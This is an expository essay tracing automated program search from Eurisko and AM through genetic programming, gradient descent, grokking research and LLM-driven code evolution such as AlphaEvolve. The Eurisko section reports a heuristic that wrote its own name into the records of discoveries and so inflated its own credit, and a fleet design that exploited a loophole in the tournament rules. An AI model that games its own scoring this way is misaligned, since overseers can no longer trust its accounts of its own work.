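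The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, with heavy armour and many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and five of the opponent's 20. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one, which Eurisko destroyed in the fifth exchange. The fleet won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

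Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours he reviewed its results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He wrote that neither could have won alone. Eurisko produced all the innovative designs, while Lenat sometimes caught a faulty rule that would have wasted a lot of computing time.

Eurisko's ship designs exploited the tournament's rulebook rather than any principle of naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat pointed out that this was legitimate, since the goal was to win the tournament. Such a discovery would not have helped a search for general ability.

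Eurisko's results were more modest in mathematics, where there were no battles to settle which idea was better. In about 500 hours, it examined another thousand concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics. One was that if a program needs the inverse of a function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. This came from Eurisko's finding that multiplying numbers was quick but factoring them was slow. None of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already searched these fields too thoroughly for Eurisko to find one.

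Eurisko also had trouble judging and improving itself. Every concept had a rating from 0 to 1,000 and a record of the person or heuristic that had created it. These records were ordinary data that heuristics could change. The heuristic that was credited with other heuristics' discoveries had added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat also stored Eurisko's main control procedure in a form the program could edit, hoping it would make improvements. He reported that these edits always led to bugs.

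### Competing explanations of AM

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown reexamined AM's success and argued that it had benefited from a close fit between Lisp and mathematics. Because Lisp has mathematical foundations, a small change to a short Lisp definition tends to produce another meaningful mathematical idea. Heuristics have no such relationship with Lisp, which would explain why the same edits ruined them. Lenat had unknowingly started AM's search among many good concepts.

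Other researchers found it hard to judge any explanation because they could not tell exactly what AM did. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as an example of research that produces impressive behaviour by "somewhat obscure" techniques. At the start of their article, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, they complain that the written theory of such a program sometimes fails to match the program itself, which then lends credibility to a theory that nobody has tested. Lenat conceded that his descriptions had been sloppy in places and agreed with their general point about standards of reporting.

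Explanations of AM's performance also kept changing, and Dietterich (1987) counted three in *Lenat's AM program*. Lenat credited the heuristics in his dissertation and the representation in his paper with Brown. In 1987, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that the real limit had been a lack of "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine", meaning everyday knowledge that people share. Dietterich complained that nobody had tested any of these explanations by experiment, so the reason AM worked was still unknown more than ten years later.

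Dietterich offered a fourth explanation, that AM's ways of creating concepts produced a high proportion of interesting ones. If so, neither the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much. He cited work by Weimin Shen, who had applied a set of such operations by brute force. These produced addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square roots and logarithms, among other concepts, without editing the Lisp code of the starting concepts. This is good evidence against the idea that AM needed Lisp. Like Lenat and Brown's account, Dietterich's explanation implies that the neighbourhood was unusually rich, but it attributes the richness to the operations rather than the language.

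Kenneth Haase tested his ideas by rebuilding Eurisko as a new program, Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) considered Lenat and Brown's explanation correct but incomplete. Multiplication was only one edit away from AM's starting point, and finding a number's divisors was only five, so an exhaustive search would have found both. Haase was impressed instead that AM had defined numbers and primes and then used them to look for further concepts, so each new concept changed what the next edit could reach.

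Stepwise search depends on the program being able to work further on each new concept. Haase showed that CANONIZE, the heuristic behind AM's most important discovery, could never have worked on its own results. AM used it once, to create numbers as lists of identical Ts. CANONIZE could recognise only a few kinds of similarity between lists, such as having the same length or the same items in a different order, and these lists had no internal structure for it to recognise.

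Cyrano's version recorded each group, such as the group of all five-item lists, as a concept. In principle, it could then look for groups among those groups and arrive at ideas such as odd and even numbers or fractions. But Cyrano was unfinished in 1987, and Haase wrote that it had not advanced far enough to show how to choose among the many possible new concepts. His explanation of AM's problems is convincing, but Cyrano never showed that his solution worked.

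Some of these questions may now be answerable. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code of both programs in a public archive of Stanford files in November 2023. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 has published a version of Eurisko that runs on modern computers.

### Genetic programming

From the late 1980s, the computer scientist John Koza developed genetic programming into a general method. It assumed far less than Lenat's programs, since it had no heuristics about what was interesting. Koza started with a population of random programs, scored each one on a set of test cases, and bred the next generation from the better ones.

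The programs were trees, in which each operation branches into its inputs. For example, the program (x + 1) × y has the multiplication at the top, with x + 1 on one branch and y on the other. To breed two programs, the computer replaces a branch of one with a branch of the other. Replacing x + 1 with the branch x × x from another program gives (x × x) × y. If every operation accepts every kind of value, the result always runs, so the search wastes no time on invalid programs. A branch is also a group of operations that already work together, which partly answers Minsky's objection to Friedberg.

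Genetic programming found formulas to fit data, controllers for simulated robots, and designs for electronic circuits. By the end of the 1990s, Koza's group had evolved filter circuits that matched earlier patented inventions. Circuits suit the method well. A simulator can measure how far a filter's output is from the target at many frequencies and add up the errors, so small improvements change the score. Adjusting a component's value also usually changes the output only slightly.

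In longer runs, the programs tended to keep growing after they had stopped improving, a pattern researchers call bloat. One cause is that useless code protects useful code. Suppose a program has ten operations that matter and ten that do nothing, and that replacing any operation that matters ruins it. A random replacement then ruins the program half the time. With 90 useless operations instead of ten, it does so only a tenth of the time. After ten generations with one replacement each, a line of descent from the longer program has a 35% chance of being intact, against 0.1% for the shorter one. Selection therefore favours the longer program, even though both score the same.

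The padding makes each program slower to run and makes edits less likely to have any effect. Langdon's Fibonacci programs show how large programs can grow this way. Researchers can limit program size or reward shorter programs, but this controls the growth without producing better programs.

Koza also let programs evolve subroutines, which he called automatically defined functions. These made parity problems with several bits much easier, because a program could evolve a two-bit parity routine once and call it repeatedly. But the routines normally lasted only for one run, and the next problem started from a new population of random programs.

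Programs with loops were especially difficult. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (Rosin, 2019) reports that even in 2019, searches that wrote looping programs from scratch without language models had reached only the level of introductory programming exercises. Most problems that need a clever algorithm, such as fast sorting, were out of reach unless someone supplied substantial knowledge about the problem.

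Stepwise search stalled partly because it scored programs by how many test cases they got right, which can favor special cases over general solutions. Suppose a program must add the squares of the numbers from 1 to x, and the test cases are x = 1, 2 and 3, with answers 1, 5 and 14. Adding the line "if x is 2, return 5" gets one more case right, and a similar line gets another. A loop needs a counter, a running total, a multiplication and a jump back to the start, and the program may get nothing right until all of them are in place. Rosin observed that ordinary hill climbing adds special cases until the program has no room for more, and the resulting program fails on new inputs.

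Rosin's remedy was to delay the search's move to a better program. For a fixed number of trials, his system, MAKESPEARE, moves among programs that score at least as well as a threshold. It records the best program it finds but moves to it only when the period ends, and that program's score then becomes the new threshold. The search thus passes over many small gains from special cases and has time to find a larger gain, which is more likely to come from a loop that works on all inputs.

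This simple change produced good results. MAKESPEARE solved a benchmark problem that no earlier system had solved, and it rediscovered comb sort, a fast sorting method. Its programs had 32 instructions, each with 14 possible operations and up to 16 operands, which allows about 10^75 programs. On the hardest problems, Rosin allowed 30 runs of up to a billion programs each. Rosin also cites a 2017 comparison in which a similar form of hill climbing, with a single current program and no breeding, was competitive with genetic programming on common problems without loops. Breeding is therefore not essential, at least for short programs.

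### Weighing the explanations

Poor representations explain much of the stall. The best evidence comes from AM and Eurisko, where similar edits worked on mathematical concepts, failed on heuristics, and began to work again once Lenat had redesigned the language. But nobody ran this as a controlled experiment, and Lenat judged many of the results himself. Samuel's program, by contrast, had a good representation from the start. Changing its weights was easy because Samuel had already done the hard part by choosing the features.

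A weak score explains Friedberg's failure and the trouble with loops. It also fits Eurisko's results, which were best where an outside test was available and worst where the program had to rely on its own ratings. A simulated battle produced a clear result in two to 30 minutes, whereas a new heuristic might have to produce a dozen concepts before anyone could tell whether it was any good. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept. But a good score was not enough, since Samuel's program had one and still could not go beyond its list of features.

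The most general explanation is that the searches failed to build on earlier results. Friedberg's machine made real progress only when people divided the problem for it, and genetic programming usually discarded its subroutines at the end of a run. AM is the most informative case because it did accumulate results for a while, using lists to define numbers and numbers to define primes. It stopped when its concepts had changed but it was still using the same methods to make new ones.

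This suggests that poor representation and lack of accumulation are largely the same problem. A designer can make the first few steps easy, as Lenat did without realising it. After that, the search has to keep changing its own neighbourhood so that the next steps are easy too, and none of these systems did so for long.

More computing power would have helped some of these early projects. Rosin's main experiments took ten days in total on six four-core computers. If each core ran three billion instructions a second, an IBM 704, at about 40,000 a second, would have needed roughly 50,000 years to do the same work. Friedberg could not have found a sorting program on that machine even with Rosin's method. But Friedberg's own method would have needed a computer 1,000 times as fast just to match random guessing on the IBM 704, and Lenat and Feigenbaum denied that computing time had been the limit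 for AM and Eurisko.

Computing power also limited which methods researchers could try. In 1959, Samuel described an alternative to his own approach, which was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He expected this to lead to general-purpose learning machines, whereas his own method needed a new program for every task. But computers of the time could only simulate networks that were tiny compared with animal nervous systems, and he judged that practical devices were a long way off.

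## Gradient descent on network weights as a search for programs

Samuel's hopes for randomly connected networks were broadly justified, since the most capable AI systems of 2026 are large networks trained by gradient descent. But gradient descent did badly when researchers used it to search for ordinary code, and those failures help explain why it works on networks.

### Blending code to give it a gradient

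A differentiable interpreter gives source code a gradient by running a blend of programs. Each place in the program holds a probability for every instruction that could go there. If a place is 70% "add" and 30% "multiply", and its inputs are 2 and 3, the result is 5 with probability 70% and 6 with probability 30%. Later instructions process this mixture in the same way. The probability of the correct final output then changes smoothly with the percentages, so backpropagation can calculate how to adjust them. If every percentage ends up at 0 or 100, the blend is an ordinary program.

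In *TerpreT* (2016), Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues tested this method against older ones. A researcher describes a kind of program once in their language, also called TerpreT, and the system translates the description for several search methods, so each gets the same problem. Two of the methods were constraint solvers, which treat the examples as conditions the program must meet and use logic to rule out many programs at a time. The 12 tasks involved Turing machines, logic circuits and two simple programming languages. The constraint solver Sketch solved all 12. Gradient descent solved six, even when a single successful run was enough to count a task as solved. The other constraint solver took 1.9 seconds to find a circuit that adds three bits, while gradient descent failed in all 2,400 runs. With five times as many training steps, three of 2,400 runs succeeded.

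Gaunt and colleagues then designed a simple problem to show what goes wrong. It has a ring of switches, each set to 0 or 1. The first switch is 0 and every switch must match its neighbours, so all of them must be 0. A person can work this out by going round the ring. Gradient descent starts by giving each switch a random probability of being 1, and one stretch of the ring may settle on 0 while another settles on 1. A switch on the border then stays at 50%, because moving it either way worsens one match as much as it improves the other. The switches beyond it already match their other neighbours, so the border stays where it is. A ring of 64 switches has at least three billion of these dead ends.

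| Switches in the ring | Runs that succeeded, standard settings | Runs that succeeded, best of 100 settings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 53% | 100% |
| 16 | 14% | 100% |
| 32 | 0% | 70% |
| 64 | 0% | 80% |
| 128 | 0% | 0% |

Minor peaks were the whole difficulty on this problem, although Minsky had thought they were less of a danger to a search than flat ground.

### Room around a solution

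*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) proposes a more general reason why blended programs get stuck. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, and the correct output is always 0. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is a solution, so the solutions form a cross. If both weights range from −1 to 1, about 5.6% of all settings bring the product ab within 0.01 of zero. If the task had only one correct setting, about 0.008% of settings would lie within 0.01 of it. Solutions that leave some weights free to vary therefore take up a much larger share of the possible settings.

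The theory measures this freedom with the learning coefficient, λ. If a task fixes all d parameters of a model, λ is d/2. The more freedom a solution leaves, the smaller λ is. One of Clift and colleagues' examples is a blended Turing machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A. Its code has 30 adjustable numbers, but near one solution 14 of them can vary without affecting the result, so λ is at most (30 − 14)/2 = 8 instead of 15.

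The role of λ is clearest in a Bayesian search, which gives every setting a probability and raises it for settings that explain the examples well. With n examples, such a search favours regions where nK + λ ln n is small, where K is the average error per example and λ ln n is a penalty for lack of room. A wrong program with plenty of room can therefore be favoured over the right one. Suppose the right program has K = 0 and λ = 8, and a wrong one has K = 0.2 and λ = 2. With 100 examples, the totals are 37 for the right program and 29 for the wrong one, so the search favours the wrong one. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 55 and 214, so it favours the right one.

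Clift and colleagues call these traps "siren minima". They suggest using more examples, and also changing the programming language, for instance by adding subroutines, to give the right program more room. They think it is reasonable to hypothesize that the same traps stop gradient descent, but the theory covers only Bayesian learning. The theory also isn't needed to explain the ring of switches, where Gaunt and colleagues proved that the loss has dead ends.

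### Why large networks rarely get stuck

Allowing gradient descent more parts than the solution needed did help it in Gaunt and colleagues' experiments. In the search for a NAND circuit, 36% of runs succeeded with two gates and two wires, the minimum, and 60% succeeded with three of each. The three-bit adder also became easier to find with spare gates and wires. Constraint solvers, by contrast, generally slowed down as the problem grew.

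A dead end is a flat spot where the loss rises in every direction. If each direction at a flat spot had an independent 50% chance of rising, about one flat spot in 16,000 would be a dead end with 14 directions, and practically none would be dead ends with a billion directions. The directions are not really independent, so this is only a rough picture, but it agrees with an earlier argument, cited by Gaunt and colleagues, that dead ends become rare as networks get wider.

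The best evidence that large networks don't get stuck in this way comes from a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who trained standard image-recognition networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks still learned nearly every label, which they must have memorised because the labels had no pattern. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks also did well on photographs they had never seen. Spare capacity explains why training succeeds in both cases, but it doesn't explain why a network that could memorise the correct labels learns something that also works on new photographs.

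### The hypothesis that networks learn programs

Any setting of a network's weights is a program in the broad sense. In a narrower sense, a program is a computation built from simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. Researchers who study the insides of networks commonly hypothesize that gradient descent tends to find simple programs of this narrower kind, and that this is why networks handle new data well. On this view, training is a practical way of doing something like what Solomonoff's prior does in theory.

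A table listing the right answer for every possible image of 1,000 black or white dots would need 2^1000 entries. Networks handle much larger images with a few million weights, which is possible only if the task has structure they can exploit. Mathematicians have also found functions that a deep network can represent with few weights but that require exponentially many in a shallow one. These functions tend to be naturally computed in steps. However, these results cover only what a network can represent, not what gradient descent will find.

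More direct evidence comes from looking inside trained networks. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced connections through InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A neuron that responds to cars takes its input from neurons that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies, and these in turn depend on detectors for simpler shapes. Nobody designed these detectors, yet the network uses the same edge detectors for many objects, much as a programmer reuses subroutines.

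### A network that learned to add

The most complete example is a small transformer that learned modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to take two numbers from 0 to 112 and predict the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 and 20 give 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800, and received only the pairs and their answers.

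The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on these rose sharply to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported such late jumps in 2022 and called them "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It turns each number into an angle, so that each step of 1 turns the angle by, for example, 14/113 of a full circle, or about 45 degrees. It then combines the sines and cosines of the angles A and B for the two numbers, using a rule from school trigonometry:

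cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

A similar rule gives the sine. The sine and cosine together determine the angle for the sum. An angle that passes a full circle starts again from zero, just as the sum does at 113. For each possible answer, the network computes the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle for the sum. The result is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for all the others.

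One step size is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. Eight steps of 14/113 of a circle make 112/113 of a circle, so an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore also uses steps of 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 and adds up the results. Nanda and colleagues call these five step sizes frequencies. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by eight would score about 1.4.

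The weights fit this description closely. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these frequencies in the outputs, the loss fell by 70%, so the other components had been slightly harmful. Removing any one of the five made the loss much higher.

They could then measure how much of the method was present at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric method grew steadily, although the loss on both training and unseen pairs hardly changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply, so the apparently sudden discovery came at the end of a long series of small steps.

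The training examples alone could hardly have guided those steps, because the network already answered all of them correctly. The guidance came from weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. This favours the trigonometric method, which works with smaller weights than memorisation does. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks without weight decay or a similar technique never learned to add unseen pairs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the process as a contest between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) later found that when networks began to generalise, the overall size of their weights was typically 42% of what it had been at the point of memorisation.

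He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain where the frequencies come from, using a simpler two-layer network. Its random starting weights amount to a faint mixture of waves of every frequency. Within each neuron, the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned grows exponentially faster than the rest and becomes dominant. In a network with 512 neurons that added on a 23-hour clock, the neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron gives a noisy answer, but combining many neurons' answers cancels the noise.

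This shows how a complete method can grow by small steps. A faint wave already helps a little, strengthening it helps more, and many waves can grow side by side. In a blended program, by contrast, the possible instructions compete for the same place, and a wrong choice there disrupts everything that follows. Gaunt and colleagues offered a similar explanation in 2016, when another system, controlled by a neural network, solved problems that theirs could not. They speculated that its redundant design let several partial solutions develop without interfering with each other.

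### How well the explanations hold up

Spare parameters are the best-supported proposed explanation for why gradient descent works on networks. Gaunt and colleagues saw the benefit directly in small circuits, and He and colleagues proved how the competition among frequencies works in the case they studied. But spare parameters also make memorising easier, so they can't explain why networks generalise.

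A bias towards simple solutions would explain it. In Nanda and colleagues' network, this bias came from weight decay, which people had added. But the bias can fail. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) describes networks that trained on 20% of the sums on a 127-hour clock. They learned the wave-based method when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was 0.001 or 0.002, but ended up memorising when it was 0.005.

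Small weights are also not the same as a simple program. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that all 20 networks trained on modular multiplication showed the late jump in accuracy on unseen examples. But on parity rules with only a few relevant bits, accuracy on training and unseen examples rose together. The weights also ended up larger than when the network first fitted its training examples, so a preference for small weights can't explain its success on unseen ones.

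Singular learning theory offers a more precise measure of simplicity, the learning coefficient λ, which is smaller when more of the parameter space performs nearly as well as the best parameters. Clift and colleagues proved that if a small Turing machine solves a problem, λ for that problem is also small. Troiani and Murfet (2026) connect λ to Solomonoff's prior in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. They construct a program that picks a model's parameters at random and generates data from the result. Solomonoff's sum includes this program, so it must give the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the program gives them. Describing n observations therefore takes at most about nL + λ ln n nats plus a constant, where L is the model's lowest average loss on them. With 1,000 observations, each unit of λ adds about ten bits to this bound.

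The mathematics of singular learning theory is solid, but it describes a Bayesian learner that averages over all possible weights at once. Gradient descent follows a single path, and nobody has proved that it favours solutions that occupy a large volume of weight space to the same degree. Abbe and Sandon's theorem that gradient descent can learn anything efficiently learnable doesn't prove this either, because it requires a specially built starting network. For ordinary networks, the theory is a promising but unproven account of the bias.

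### Is it really a program?

The word "program" may be too loose for the hypothesis to be tested. Every network consists of layers of simple operations, so in one sense all of them compute by combining pieces. Supporters reply that the claim is about the structure that training creates. A table of all 12,769 sums and the trigonometric method give the same answers in different ways, and researchers can tell which one a network uses by removing parts of it.

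Even so, researchers have interpreted networks that learned the same task as running different programs. Some networks appear to add angles (the "clock" method), others appear to average two points on a circle (the "pizza" method), and one network can contain both. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, the remainders of a whole number from 0 to 90 on division by 7 and 13 determine that number. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, such as numbers roughly eight apart, and only the right answer belongs to every group. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern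 in networks of several designs and depths. They also predicted that the number of frequencies would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, the number at which sums wrap around to zero, and their experiments supported this.

The disagreement is therefore partly about the level of description, as when two programmers implement the same algorithm in different code. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) suggests a way to make such distinctions exact. It studies how errors in different parts of a Turing machine's code affect its output, and shows that the pattern of these effects determines the shape of the loss around that program. The loss can have different shapes around two algorithms with identical outputs. Distinguishing algorithms this way would largely answer the objection if the method extended to transformers, but so far it covers only Turing machines with noisy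 code.

Another objection is that clean cases are rare, and most of them involve tiny networks that do arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took much manual work and that their measures apply only to this kind of task. The usual reply is that researchers may be studying larger networks in the wrong way. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running video games. They learned little about how it worked, even though it was running programs.

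Modular multiplication is a better example because researchers did eventually find the structure. Earlier studies had found a confusing mixture of all frequencies in networks that learned it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture came from using a tool suited to addition. The networks turn multiplication into addition by replacing each number with an exponent. On a seven-hour clock, for instance, 2 is 3^2 and 6 is 3^3, so their product is 3^5, which is 5. The networks are as orderly as the ones that add when described in terms of these exponents. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the trigonometric method in an image generator.

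This reply shows only that an untidy network may still contain a program. Because the hypothesis is compatible with both tidy and untidy networks, the untidy ones don't support it. The evidence that large language models contain programs is therefore mostly indirect.

### Longer inputs and tangled insides

An ordinary program can handle inputs of any length. The five-line routine for finding the largest number works on ten items or ten million. Gaunt and colleagues noted in 2016 that networks trained on short sequences often struggled with longer ones. The addition network can't handle anything beyond its original task, because it stores angles for 113 numbers and can't represent any others.

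A fixed circuit is a kind of program, but if gradient descent could find only fixed circuits, it would be a poor route to advanced cognition. Language models can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, so the number of steps they can take does not depend on their number of layers. They can also write code with loops and have a computer run it. The whole system can therefore carry out long procedures, even if the weights contain no method that works reliably at every length.

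*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) raises an objection that matters more for continuing the search. It suggests that gradient descent tends to produce "fractured entangled" networks, in which information that belongs together is stored in separate places and abilities that should be independent interfere with each other. Kumar and colleagues compared networks that each produced the same picture. Those trained by gradient descent were tangled inside, while those from an open-ended evolutionary search were much more orderly. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that ordinary tests hardly reveal the problem, because both kinds of network can produce the right outputs.

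A tangled network is still likely to have poor neighbours, because improving one ability would often damage another. But gradient descent doesn't always produce tangles. In the addition network, 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer each worked almost entirely at a single frequency. Training a network to produce only one picture also does little to make it organise its knowledge, whereas a language model has to use the same knowledge in many contexts. How tangled the largest models are, and how much this slows further training, is unknown.

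### What gradient descent had found by December 2026

Programs found by gradient descent can now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that the manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later, which had a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (*New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics,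 noted that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026).

Gradient descent searched for the model's weights, and the trained model then searched for the proofs in these manuscripts. People chose the problems but did little to steer the search for proofs, since most problems took only one prompt. The ability to get from a problem to a proof was in the program that gradient descent had found.

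That program relied heavily on human writing in its training text, which supplied the definitions, the known theorems, the standard techniques and a vast number of worked proofs. This reliance is sometimes easy to trace. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues said in their November 2026 report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

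The new proofs were not in the text, and some contradicted assumptions found there. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had typically assumed that the time needed grows essentially as the square of the list's length. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that this is false. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof in their October 2026 paper *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The improvement is tiny, but a model that only repeated what experts had written would have repeated the assumption rather than disproved it.

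It is much harder to tell how much of the model's general method for finding proofs came from people. The addition network did not get its trigonometric method from people, because its training data contained sums and answers but no trigonometry. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Nanda and colleagues cite a study in which it picked up many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and reinvented human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. But a language model is trained on human reasoning about nearly every subject, and nobody has yet worked out from its weights how it finds proofs. Gradient descent can evidently turn human writing into a program that goes beyond that writing in mathematics. Whether it could find such a program without the writing is unknown. AlphaZero does not settle the question, because its success depended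 on having the complete rules of chess and a clear result at the end of each game.

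## Evolving source code with language models

Gradient descent did badly at searching for source code directly, but it produces language models that are good at proposing changes to source code. Code evolution uses such a model to make the edits in an otherwise traditional search. The model edits a program, an evaluator runs and scores the result, and the search stores promising programs for further editing.

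A search that uses a language model to edit programs can reach in one step programs that would otherwise take several single-token changes. For example, turning a five-line routine that finds the largest number into one that finds the second-largest takes several additions, and a search that changes one token at a time gets no reward for the first of them. A language model can make all the additions in one edit because its training text contained many programs that keep track of two values. The edited program usually runs because its names and brackets match.

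In principle, a model can write any program in a single edit. The search is still manageable because the model gives most of the probability to a few sensible edits. An edit with probability P takes about 1/P attempts to appear, so the model acts as a prior over programs, given the one it is editing.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such edits are. They picked 36 moments at which a search had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. In the median case, all ten new programs ran and the evaluator accepted them. Almost none matched the original program exactly, but the median score was 76% of the original's. These prompts had already led to a success, so the figures probably overstate the models' reliability. By contrast, in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*,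 Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found that programs written in one go for machine learning competitions almost never ran without errors. The task descriptions left out small details of the data, and the model had to debug its programs before the search could use them.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2025) traces its work on code evolution to FunSearch, which it introduced in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines. It found new constructions in combinatorics and a new rule for packing items into bins as they arrive, but used millions of samples from small language models.

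AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, can edit whole files with hundreds of lines, in any programming language. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that thousands of samples are enough, although the system worked on different problems from FunSearch. AlphaEvolve also improves with better models, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones.

The user supplies a program that runs, however crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores, and can add background such as equations or research papers. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

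1. It chooses a parent from its store of programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs into a prompt with their scores, the user's background material and instructions for proposing a change.
3. A language model replies with passages to find in the parent and new text to replace them.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. It adds promising programs to the store, with their scores, for use in later prompts.

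In one illustration, the parent is an image classifier built from three blocks of layers. The model outputs an explanation that the network is too small, along with an edit that replaces the three blocks with six and adds weight decay to the training method to prevent overfitting. This single edit changes two distant parts of the file for related reasons.

The store uses two older methods to preserve variety. MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell, so an unusual program only has to beat programs that resemble it. Island models divide the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs.

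AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate one program because it needs relatively few programs. It saves time by running easy tests first and dropping programs that fail them. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced most of its edits, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced better ones.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The best-known result from AlphaEvolve is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix can be treated as four 2 by 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years, nobody found a method of this kind that used fewer multiplications and worked for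 ordinary numbers, although an earlier AI system had reached 47 for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

In every method of this kind, each multiplication is between a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix and a weighted sum of entries from the second, and each entry in the answer is a weighted sum of the products. With 48 multiplications, there are 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights to choose, and they must satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations exactly.

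AlphaEvolve edited a program that searched for these weights by gradient descent, rather than the weights themselves. Novikov and colleagues supplied a standard version of the program as the starting point. The program reduced the error in the equations until the weights were nearly right, and the evaluator then rounded them to integers or half-integers to get an exact method.

The evaluator ran each program from many random starting points on several matrix sizes. For each size, it scored the program on the smallest number of multiplications it reached and the share of starting points that reached that number. The share matters a great deal to a stepwise search, because scoring only new records would have given the search no guidance between them. For example, if an edit raises the share of runs that reach 49 multiplications from 10% to 30%, the score improves even though the record does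 not.

Novikov and colleagues show one evolved program that differs from its ancestor by 15 mutations. It starts from smaller weights and adds random noise that fades during the run. It also adds a gradually increasing penalty for weights that are far from integers or half-integers. The penalty takes about a dozen lines that work only together, so random changes to single tokens would have had almost no chance of producing it. A language model could draw on the many published programs that use similar penalties.

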